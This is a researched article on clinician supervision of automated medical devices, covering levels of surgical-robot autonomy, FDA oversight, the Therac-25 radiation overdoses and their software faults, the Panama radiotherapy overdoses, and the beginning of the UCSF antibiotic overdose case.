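# Robotic surgery under clinician supervision: past automation errors and the stepwise introduction of autonomy

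## What supervision means when a machine treats a patient

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled device that holds or moves instruments during an operation, whether or not it decides anything itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first one in 1993, an arm called AESOP that positioned the surgeon's camera. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) counted 49 surgical robots among the agency's clearances from 2015 to 2023. In 42 of them the surgeon keeps continuous control, often by teleoperation, in which the instruments follow the surgeon's hand movements at a console. The other seven can carry out part of a procedure themselves under what engineers call supervised autonomy, meaning that a clinician watches and can stop the machine or take over.

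Computers have also controlled dangerous medical equipment outside the operating room since the 1980s, and some of the worst accidents happened there. A clinician or trained operator was present at nearly all of the accidents that shaped this field. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while operators sat at its controls. In 2013, a teenager in a computerised hospital swallowed almost forty times the intended dose of an antibiotic after a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had all handled the order.

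This is awkward because most people rely on a clinician's presence as the safeguard. In the interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be in the room even while the robot operated, and to intervene if necessary. Manufacturers rely on the same idea. According to Lee and colleagues, the robots that now have some autonomy limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the machine will do. Yet a person standing next to the machine has often failed to prevent harm, partly because of how much of the work the machine had taken over and when it left the human something to decide.

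### Six levels of autonomy

Carmakers and their regulators had a scale for self-driving vehicles by 2016, but medical robotics had none. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial in Science Robotics, proposed one with six levels.

| Level | What the machine does | What the human does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Makes every movement | A teleoperated robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
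| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies a movement | Keeps continuous control | A robot with "virtual fixtures", software boundaries that constrain where the surgeon can move the instrument |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs one task after a human starts it | Sets the task, monitors, intervenes | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan | TSolution One, which mills bone for a hip or knee implant |
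| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A hypothetical "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | A hypothetical "robotic surgeon" |

Lee and colleagues found no robot at Level 4 or 5 among those the FDA had cleared by December 2023. Specialists disagree over where some existing machines belong. *Surgery 4.0*, for instance, places bone milling at Level 4.

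The largest change for a supervisor comes between Levels 1 and 2. At Level 1 the surgeon controls the instrument continuously, so when a surgeon who sees unexpected bleeding stops moving, the instrument stops too. At Level 2, Yang and colleagues write, the operator has discrete control, meaning control at particular moments. The surgeon sets the task and starts it, and the robot continues until it finishes or somebody interrupts. AquaBeam, a robot for prostate surgery that Lee and colleagues put at this level, removes tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete. Hesitating, which stops the instrument at Level 1, therefore lets the operation continue at Level 2.

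At Level 3, an important part of the human's decision moves to before the robot touches the patient. TSolution One's software designs a plan around the patient's anatomy, the surgeon accepts it, and the robot cuts while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Supervision therefore includes both judging the plan and watching the robot carry it out. Skill at watching is little help in judging the plan, because a robot that follows a bad plan perfectly will look as if it is working well. Yang and colleagues say that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform a task without close oversight, but surgeons are expected to supervise TSolution One more closely than that.

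At Level 4, the robot would also make medical decisions, so the supervisor would have to check whether it had chosen the right treatment and was delivering that treatment properly. The comparison with a resident (a doctor in specialist training) is only partly apt. Senior surgeons let residents operate, but they have usually watched the same resident for years and have some idea of where that resident will make mistakes.

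A high level of autonomy does not necessarily mean high risk, and Lee and colleagues caution that risk depends on the procedure. One of the three Level 3 machines they identified harvests hair follicles for transplants, while many robots with no autonomy work beside major blood vessels. Yang and colleagues argue that through Levels 1 to 4 the treating physician remains in control "to a significant extent", since the robot is essentially doing what the physician commands. This seems right as a description of who gives the orders, but a physician who gives an order may not be able to prevent an injury after giving it.

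### What a supervisor needs in order to prevent harm

To prevent a machine from injuring a patient, the supervisor needs a sign that something is wrong, the knowledge to interpret it, time to act and a working way to stop the machine. If any one of these is missing, even a careful supervisor may be unable to prevent the injury.

A warning sign may come from a screen, from the patient's condition or from seeing the instruments directly. Surgeons at a robot console have a poorer direct view. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons absorbed in the console cannot clearly see the operating table, the patient, the robot or the team, and that collisions between a robotic arm, the bedside assistant's arm and the patient are common. Colleagues at the bedside can make up for some of this. But they have less to do because the surgeon now controls more of the instruments,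 and they can become disengaged from the operation too.

Even a supervisor who has plenty of signs may lack the knowledge to understand them. *Human control of AI systems* gives two examples from outside medicine, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Alarms sounded in both, but the operators could not work out what had failed or how to recover. A surgeon supervising a robot needs to know, among other things, what the robot's current action is meant to achieve, and a surgeon trained only in the operation itself may not know this.

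To prevent an injury, the supervisor must notice a fault, understand it and act before it reaches the patient. If a cutting tool is five millimetres from a nerve and moving towards it at ten millimetres a second, the supervisor has half a second, which is less than most people need to recognise an unexpected movement and press a button. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by a deputy director of the FDA's office for surgical devices, lists among the risks of autonomy that the machine may execute an error before the user can interrupt it. Slower tools and wider margins around delicate anatomy give the supervisor more time to respond, while telling the surgeon to be vigilant helps very little.

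The means of stopping the robot must also work, and in surgery stopping is rarely enough. If a robot halts halfway through a suture, somebody must close the wound by hand, with the right instruments ready. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, therefore argues that each automated function should have stated failure modes, a handover plan, a list of who may override it and a named supervisor who is accountable. Where no human could react in time, engineers can fit an interlock, a mechanism that physically or electrically prevents a machine from acting in an unsafe state. An interlock works even if nobody notices the danger, so removing one gives the supervisor a task that may be impossible.

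### How attention fails

Even a supervisor with a clear screen and a good stop button may not use them. Three kinds of failure come up repeatedly.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong. Experience reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

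Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that do not matter. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports 187 warnings per patient per day in one hospital's intensive care units.

Situational awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what it means. A supervisor loses this awareness when the machine leaves them too little to do, and is then slow to notice a problem or unable to respond properly.

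The first two failures are hard to fix together because reducing one may worsen the other. *Deciding with the machine* describes two hospital scenes. In one, a ward nurse gets the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable on examination, and after weeks of false alarms she dismisses it by reflex. In the other, a novice puts off reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has not flagged anything. Cutting the number of alerts helps the nurse, but it may also make the novice more likely to trust the absence of an alert. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating decision software, calls the novice's error "AI omission trust", meaning that people take the absence of an alert as active reassurance, whether or not they know how often the system misses things.

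AHRQ notes that software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning. As a result, software can retain alerts that everyone ignores, which protect the developer more than the patient.

Trust causes similar problems with machines that act by themselves. *Let Me Take Over* points out that performance suffers when a supervisor trusts a system too much and rarely intervenes, or trusts it too little and intervenes too often. The right amount of trust depends on how often the machine fails, which is frequently unknown when a hospital first buys it.

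### How devices reach the market, and how the FDA hears of harm

The evidence a manufacturer needs before selling a medical device in the United States depends on the device's risk. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains the main routes. For a device of low or moderate risk, the manufacturer normally files a 510(k) notification showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called its predicate. If there is no predicate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, and a device that succeeds this way can serve as a predicate for later ones. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. An older industry survey cited by Yang and colleagues put the average cost of reaching the market at $31 million for a 510(k) device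 and $94 million for one with premarket approval. Of the 49 robots reviewed by Lee and colleagues, 44 came through 510(k) and five through De Novo, and only 19 had accompanying clinical testing data. Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may mean a moderate-risk device needs premarket approval. Some software that advises clinicians on a diagnosis, dose or treatment, or warns them of an error, falls outside device regulation. One condition of this exemption for clinical decision support is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice, so the exemption depends on human supervision.

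Even the strictest review misses some problems. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that reached the market over the past decade later had serious recalls. The FDA learns of some problems through adverse event reports, which describe a death, injury or malfunction in which a device may have played a part. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file these reports, and doctors and patients can choose to. The reports help identify kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated, but they cannot show how common those failures are. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using them to calculate or compare rates. Many events go unreported, and a report does not establish that the device caused the injury. Often nobody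 has examined the device. The number of times the device was used is also usually missing, which makes a count of reports hard to interpret. Twenty reports of burns would be alarming for a robot that surgeons had used 500 times, but much less so for one used 500,000 times.

The reports that do arrive are often late or vague. Schneider (2025) reports in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that between September 2019 and December 2022, more than a million reports, nearly 30% of the total, were late or lacked valid dates. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for high-risk devices and 6.9% for low-risk ones, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Some manufacturers also bundle many events into a single summary report. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten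 worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study that found 11% of such summaries were wrongly listed as containing just one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a database that is meant to hold reports on all the products it regulates. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects it to make device reports easier to search and compare (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026), but the duty to report has not changed. Easier comparison may even do harm if readers treat the number of reports as a rate of injury. Calculating a rate requires counts of both operations and injuries, which come from trials, registries and hospital records.

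## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that treats cancer by aiming a beam of high-energy electrons or X-rays at a tumour. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had a fully computerised version ready by late 1982, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a book by the engineer Nancy Leveson, notes that there was no official inquiry. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account, drawn from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, but some gaps remain. For example, one person wrote the software, and when lawyers asked AECL's employees about that person's education and experience, none could tell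 them anything.

### The machine and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 gave two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours it used an electron beam of 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV), which magnets swept over a wider area so that no one spot received too much. For deeper tumours it drove the electrons into a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. The basic hazard of a dual-mode machine is that a patient could receive this larger current with no target or filter in the way.

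A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam. One position held the scanning magnets for electrons and another held the X-ray target and filter. In a third, the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The beam was supposed to stay off in this position. Only the two treatment positions had ion chambers, which measure the dose. Three microswitches signalled the turntable's position to the computer.

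AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-20, which also offered both kinds of treatment. It had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning, and mechanical interlocks that worked regardless of what the computer did. Its software was largely a convenience, because the machine had grown out of an older accelerator that clinics could run without a computer. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware protection. Software both positioned the turntable and checked its position. Leveson and Turner note that other companies were making the same choice, either because hardware backups didn't seem worth the expense or because engineers trusted software more.

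The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded room and typed the prescription at a terminal. When early users complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy values by pressing the return key. If the computer detected a fault, it could suspend the treatment, which forced the operator to reset the machine, or pause it, which let the operator press P to proceed, up to five times. Operators had developed alert fatigue before anybody was hurt. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator later testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible.

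### Six overdoses

The first accident happened on 3 June 1985 in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman was receiving electron-beam treatment near her collarbone after breast cancer surgery when she felt a "red-hot sensation". She told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was not possible. About two weeks later the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a red patch on her back that matched one on her front, as though a burn had gone through her. He eventually estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

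Still asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Its engineers called back three days later to say it could not. The patient sued AECL and the hospital that autumn, but even then AECL did not investigate. American rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and the FDA apparently did not hear of this injury until the following year.

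On 26 July 1985 a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. The machine shut down after five seconds and the display read "no dose". The operator pressed P each time the machine paused, as was normal practice, until it suspended treatment after the fifth pause. The patient described an "electric tingling shock" in her hip. An AECL technician later put the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer that November, and the autopsy report noted that she would have needed a total hip replacement because of the radiation damage had she lived. AECL attributed the accident to a faulty microswitch and modified the switches. Its letter asking American users to check the turntable by eye did not mention the patient's injury.

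A woman at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State developed parallel stripes of red skin on her hip after treatment in December 1985. Slots in the machine's blocking trays might have explained the stripes, but the hospital had already thrown the trays away. Staff X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL wrote in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused the damage, gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances" of such damage. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The patient survived with some scarring and minor disability.

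On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to the upper back. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining lines and saw "beam ready". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested, so she pressed P to continue the treatment.

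Inside the room, the man felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second burst came, and he felt a shock in his arm. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor did not work, so the operator learned that something was wrong only when the man pounded on the door. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about a centimetre. The man became paralysed in his left arm and both legs, lost his voice, and died five months later.

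Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL's staff told him that they knew of no other overexposures, although the company had dealt with the Hamilton overexposure months before. The staff suggested that an electrical fault had given the patient a shock. An independent engineering firm found no such fault, and the clinic resumed treatment on 7 April.

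Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, but this time the intercom worked and she heard him moaning. He had seen a flash of light, felt "fire" on the side of his face and heard a sizzling like frying eggs. He died on 1 May, and the autopsy showed radiation injury to the brain.

The last overdose happened at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The patient was prescribed 86 rads in total, including 7 from two film exposures to check his position. After these, the operator went into the room, turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the alignment, and gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The console read "beam ready". The operator turned on the beam, saw no dose on the display, and pressed P when the machine paused. The patient reported a burning feeling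 in his chest, but the console still showed only the 7 rads from the films. Based on AECL's measurements, he may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April of complications related to the overdose.

These dose figures are all rough, because clinics that later simulated the faults obtained very different totals on different machines. But the display clearly misled operators in a consistent way, by showing too little radiation. At Tyler the beam overloaded the ion chambers, which then gave a low reading. At Yakima in 1987 the turntable was in the position that had no ion chamber. The operators therefore saw a warning of an underdose, and the natural response to an underdose is to continue the treatment.

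Clinics also struggled to recognise a pattern because, until the second accident at Tyler in April 1986, none had seen more than one of these baffling injuries, and they heard little about injuries elsewhere. AECL was better placed to connect the cases, but it told Yakima that there had apparently been no others and, by Hager's account, told Tyler much the same.

### The missed edit at Tyler

Hager took the machine out of service after the second Tyler accident and worked to reproduce Malfunction 54 with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. The error appeared only when they edited the prescription quickly, and Hager needed practice before he could produce it at will. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce it, and Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre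 of the beam.

The software ran several tasks concurrently, and they exchanged information through shared variables, memory locations that more than one task can read or change. A keyboard task stored the treatment mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One task read the first byte and moved the turntable to match. A separate data-entry routine, Datent, read the other byte and set up the beam. Leveson and Turner use AECL's description to the FDA to reconstruct what went wrong, roughly as follows.

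1. The operator typed "x" and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task set a flag meaning that data entry was complete.
2. Datent read the X-ray setting, loaded the beam parameters for X-rays and called a routine named Magnet to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Magnet filled the time by calling a delay routine, Ptime, several times. Ptime checked for edits only while another flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. On every later run it ignored edits.
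4. Within the eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen showed the correction, and the turntable went to the electron position.
5. Magnet finished. Datent found the completion flag set and moved on to the next phase without reading the mode again, so the beam kept its X-ray parameters.

The patient therefore lay under equipment meant for electrons while the machine used beam settings meant for X-rays. The software apparently did not check that the two agreed. Engineers call this fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two concurrent tasks reaches the shared data first. The usual remedy is synchronisation, which makes one task wait until another has finished with the data. The Therac-25's software had no real synchronisation beyond the shared variables. The completion flag was a second weakness, because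 it recorded only that the cursor had at some time reached the command line, and it stayed set after the operator went back up to edit.

Under AECL's correction, the Magnet subroutine would clear the edit-checking flag only after it had set all the magnets, and a new variable would show whether the cursor was away from the command line. Leveson and Turner caution that AECL's description leaves some questions unanswered, but the role of typing speed is not in doubt, because two separate teams reproduced it.

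AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Testing missed this fault partly because someone using the machine carefully or for the first time was unlikely to correct a mistake and return to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The operator at Tyler could do so because she had treated so many patients, so practice that would normally be expected to make a supervisor safer made the accident more likely.

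### The counter at Yakima

The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. While the operator prepared a treatment, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, waiting for everything to be ready. On each pass it added one to a shared variable called Class3, and any nonzero value meant the turntable still needed checking.

If Class3 was not zero, a second task called a routine that checked the turntable's position and, if the position was wrong, recorded a fault in another variable. Set-Up Test allowed treatment only if that variable contained no faults. If Class3 was zero, the task skipped the position check and so recorded no fault.

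Class3 was a one-byte variable, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 therefore returned it to zero, an error known as an overflow. As a result, the software skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner explain that at Yakima the operator gave the "set" command just when Class3 was zero. The turntable was still in the field-light position, but the software did not detect this, and the machine turned on its full 25 MeV beam without a target or scanning. The beam struck the mirror, which scattered it onto the patient.

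If the operator gives the command at a moment unrelated to the counter, each of the 256 values is equally likely, so the chance that Class3 is zero is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Over 177 independent commands, the probability of at least one zero is 1 − (255/256)^177, or roughly one half. The chance of an overdose in any ordinary treatment must have been much lower, because the skipped check mattered only when the turntable was in the wrong place. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident.

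The fault was also very hard to find by testing. The scheduler started tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, Class3 would have reached zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. AECL's engineers tested a machine that seemed to be working perfectly and could not reproduce the overdose. They found the flaw only by examining the code. The repair was trivial, since the program only had to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one to it.

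The Hamilton overdose may have happened the same way. Ed Miller, an FDA official who handled the case, thought it probably had, and the "no dose" reading there is what one would expect with the turntable in the field-light position. Nobody can now establish which faults caused the overdoses at Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima in 1985.

### Probabilities that left out the software

AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983, two years before the first accident. The analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If engineers know the probability of each basic failure, they can calculate the probability of the dangerous event.

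One box in the fault tree, "Computer selects wrong energy", was given a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. Another, "Computer selects wrong mode", was given 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The probabilities could be this low because the analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and did not count any that remained. It also assumed that software does not wear out, which is true, and that computers go wrong because of faulty components or random disturbances such as electrical noise. The two numbers therefore seem to have covered only the chance that the electronics would fail while running a correct program. Both of the faults that AECL later found were errors in the program itself, which the computer carried out as written.

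The report does not seem to include a unit for its probabilities, so they can be compared only loosely with experience. If 4 × 10⁻⁹ was the chance per treatment, the wrong mode would be expected about once in 250 million treatments, but Tyler had two such events in three weeks.

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL found that the computer read the turntable's position as three bits, one for each microswitch, and that an error in a single bit could make the position ambiguous. A plunger meant to lock the turntable could also extend when the turntable was well out of place. AECL changed the coding so that the position remained clear if any one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement in safety of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000 or more.

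Yet AECL had never reproduced the switch failure, and it admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not be firm about the exact cause. Leveson and Turner suggest that the figure may have come from multiplying the small probability of a switch failure by the probabilities of the other interlocks failing. If the switches had not caused the accident, even a sound calculation of their risk of failure would not measure the safety of the machine.

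The manufacturer's safety figure did harm in Yakima. When the first patient there developed striped burns, the hospital's physicist considered an overdose but set the idea aside. He later wrote that with such an improvement in safety, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". He was not careless, because a hospital cannot audit a manufacturer's probability calculation, and the letter presented the result as analysis.

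Canadian regulators were less easily satisfied. An official report after Hamilton called for dose-rate faults to suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The clinic hired an independent consultant, who recommended a potentiometer, an electrical sensor that would measure the turntable's position separately from the computer. The Canadian regulator and the clinic's lawyer also asked for such a device, but AECL did not install one until after the sixth accident.

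### Why the Therac-20 hurt nobody, and what the recall changed

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same editing fault. His centre used the machine for teaching, and whenever a new class arrived, the machine began to blow fuses and trip circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. As the students became more proficient, the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that certain unusual editing sequences triggered the problem, and that the same bug had caused the overdoses at Tyler.

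When the Therac-20 received the same bad instructions, a hardware circuit that monitored the scanning of the beam kept the beam from turning on, and a fuse blew. The two machines shared the faulty routine but differed in their hardware protection, so comparing them comes close to a controlled experiment on the value of an interlock. A good interlock can also hide a fault. The Chicago machine had been failing in this way ever since the centre acquired it, but no one traced the cause because nobody was harmed. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. Years of safe use of the older machine were therefore evidence that its software and interlocks were safe together, but gave little assurance about the software alone.

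AECL's first remedy after Tyler was a letter telling users to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and hold its switch open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter neither described the defect nor explained the danger, and on 2 May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan. The two sides then exchanged drafts for more than a year. When the FDA asked for a documented test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed, because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". The second Yakima overdose happened during this time. According to an FDA report, an AECL manager said that the changes agreed after Tyler would have prevented it, but nobody had yet installed them.

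In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the machine. The final plan, which AECL issued that July, relied much less on the operator and on the software:

- A hardware circuit would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The previous arrangement needed three high readings and took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a fatal dose.
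- A potentiometer would show the exact position of the turntable, and interlocks would keep the beam off if the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions.
- Every fault in the measurement of dose would suspend treatment, and operators would have to re-enter all the settings.
- Messages in plain words would replace the malfunction codes.

AECL also corrected the known bugs and made more than twenty other changes to the software. Miller later wrote that the FDA could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. This modest claim is much better than AECL's claim that it had improved safety by five orders of magnitude, because it does not depend on having found every bug.

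Clinics deserve some of the credit for the changes to the Therac-25. One in Vancouver had already fitted its own interlock to check the beam current, though AECL called the interlock redundant. Users formed a group in 1986 and compared their experiences. In March 1987 they met with AECL and the regulators to agree on a list of changes. A Canadian official said the participants reached a consensus in one day.

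### Whether the lessons held

In *The Therac-25* (2017), published thirty years after the last accident, Leveson reviewed the causes and found most of them still common. Engineers in medicine, aviation and nuclear power were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, and reusing code on the assumption that long service elsewhere had made it safe. In every software-related accident she had studied, someone had produced a probability calculation showing that it could not happen. Some newer control systems she had reviewed let operators turn off alarms with no indication to the next person. Audit trails had improved, but they now held so much data that early warnings were hard to pick out. Leveson considered the FDA's regulation of medical software weak, and thought the agency put more effort into collecting reports of accelerator accidents than into preventing them. Her article is a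 short expert judgement that does not count how often each practice occurs, so it is better evidence that these practices persist than of how widespread they are.

*Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of how the machine killed two patients, blames the software bugs, but also a badly designed interface, a cryptic error code and a design that let treatment resume after the machine had registered a serious fault. It disagrees on one point with Leveson and Turner, who in 1993 called the interface "really a side issue". They were right about the first burst of radiation at Tyler, which was over in less than a second, too quickly for any wording on a screen to help. But the machine had detected a problem before the operator pressed P to resume treatment, and a full shutdown would have spared the patient the second burst. A shutdown would also have prevented the repeated attempts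 at Hamilton and Yakima.

The lessons of the Therac-25 were harder to apply in Panama, where the treatment machine worked as it should. Between August 2000 and March 2001, 28 patients at the National Oncology Institute received too much radiation because of an error in the software that calculated how long to leave the beam on. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent experts at the government's request, and their report, *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), reconstructed how this happened.

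Radiotherapists place metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. Staff traced the outline of each block into the planning software, which accepted at most four blocks per beam. When one oncologist wanted five, the physicists at first left out the smallest, which caused an error of only a few per cent. They then found that the software would accept several blocks entered as one, so they traced one loop around the inner edges of the blocks and another around the outer edges. The result was essentially correct if the loops ran in opposite directions, but if they ran in the same direction, the software underestimated the dose reaching the tumour by about half and so roughly doubled the treatment time.

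The software gave no warning and drew the blocks in the right places, as it did after a correct entry. The manual's instructions for tracing the blocks were unclear. The physicists did not check the new method against a hand calculation or a measurement, although the manual included an instruction to verify results independently. They also did not write the method down, so they sometimes traced the loops one way and sometimes the other. An outside audit in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing, tested the software with a single block and found it accurate to about 2%, but the auditors did not know that the procedure had changed.

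In November 2000, oncologists noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in patients and asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists checked the patients' charts but not the computer's output, which they assumed was right. Borrás (2006), in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, adds that the dose contours on the printed plans had an abnormal shape, which could have exposed the problem earlier. One patient moved to a private clinic partway through his treatment, and a physicist who worked at both places calculated his new treatment time from the old one. This repeated the error, and the patient received over 40% more than the prescribed dose. By August 2005, 23 of the 28 patients had died, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation.

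None of the interlocks added to the Therac-25 would have prevented these overdoses. The IAEA confirmed that the radiotherapy equipment was working properly and correctly calibrated, and it delivered what the plan specified. A single-pulse shutdown stops a beam that is far too strong, but these patients received a normal beam for about twice as long as they should have. The effective safeguard would have been an independent calculation of the treatment time before the first session, which a physicist could have done by hand.

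Borrás reports that when FDA inspectors visited the manufacturer, Multidata, in 2001, they found that it had already received at least six complaints about calculation errors involving blocks, and that the newest version of its software could make the same mistake. The FDA required Multidata to warn its customers, and in 2003 an injunction stopped it from making and selling radiotherapy devices in the United States. In Panama, prosecutors charged three of the hospital's physicists but none of its oncologists. In November 2004 the court acquitted one physicist and sentenced the other two to four years in prison, and they appealed.

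## A 39-fold antibiotic overdose in a computerised hospital, 2013

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital swallowed 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, when his evening dose should have been one tablet. UCSF had far more checks in place than there had been in Panama, where nobody recalculated the computer's treatment times by hand. The hospital's software raised two alerts about the order, and a nurse scanned a barcode before giving him the medicine.

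The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that affects the bowels. He had come for a routine colonoscopy, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Most of the public account of the overdose comes from Robert Wachter, who was then head of hospital medicine at UCSF. He heard about the case at a meeting, interviewed the staff involved and described it in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). His account is unflattering to UCSF, even though it was his employer.

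### A number in the wrong unit

Doctors usually calculate a child's dose from the child's weight, and many now use software to do it. *Weighty mistake*, a case study from the US government's patient safety site, AHRQ PSNet, explains that the software multiplies the recommended daily dose per kilogram by the patient's weight, divides by the number of doses a day, and rounds each dose to an amount that staff can measure or a piece of tablet they can break off. The software doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but if someone enters the wrong weight or unit, it still calculates a dose.

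The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the recommended dose was 5 mg for each kilogram:

5 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 193 mg

Septra contains two drugs, and doctors calculate the dose from one of them, trimethoprim. A double-strength tablet holds 160 mg of trimethoprim and 800 mg of the other drug, sulfamethoxazole, according to Pfizer's *SEPTRA- trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole tablet*, the product label. The calculated 193 mg therefore rounds to one tablet, which is 17% less than the exact figure and was also the dose the boy took at home. The doctor typed "160", meaning milligrams. But the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied by his weight again:

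160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

Rounded to the nearest half tablet, the dose came to 38½ tablets, which contained 6,160 mg of trimethoprim and almost 31 grams of sulfamethoxazole. The case is usually called a 39-fold overdose because the patient should have had a single tablet. The dose was about 32 times the 193 mg of trimethoprim that the formula recommended.

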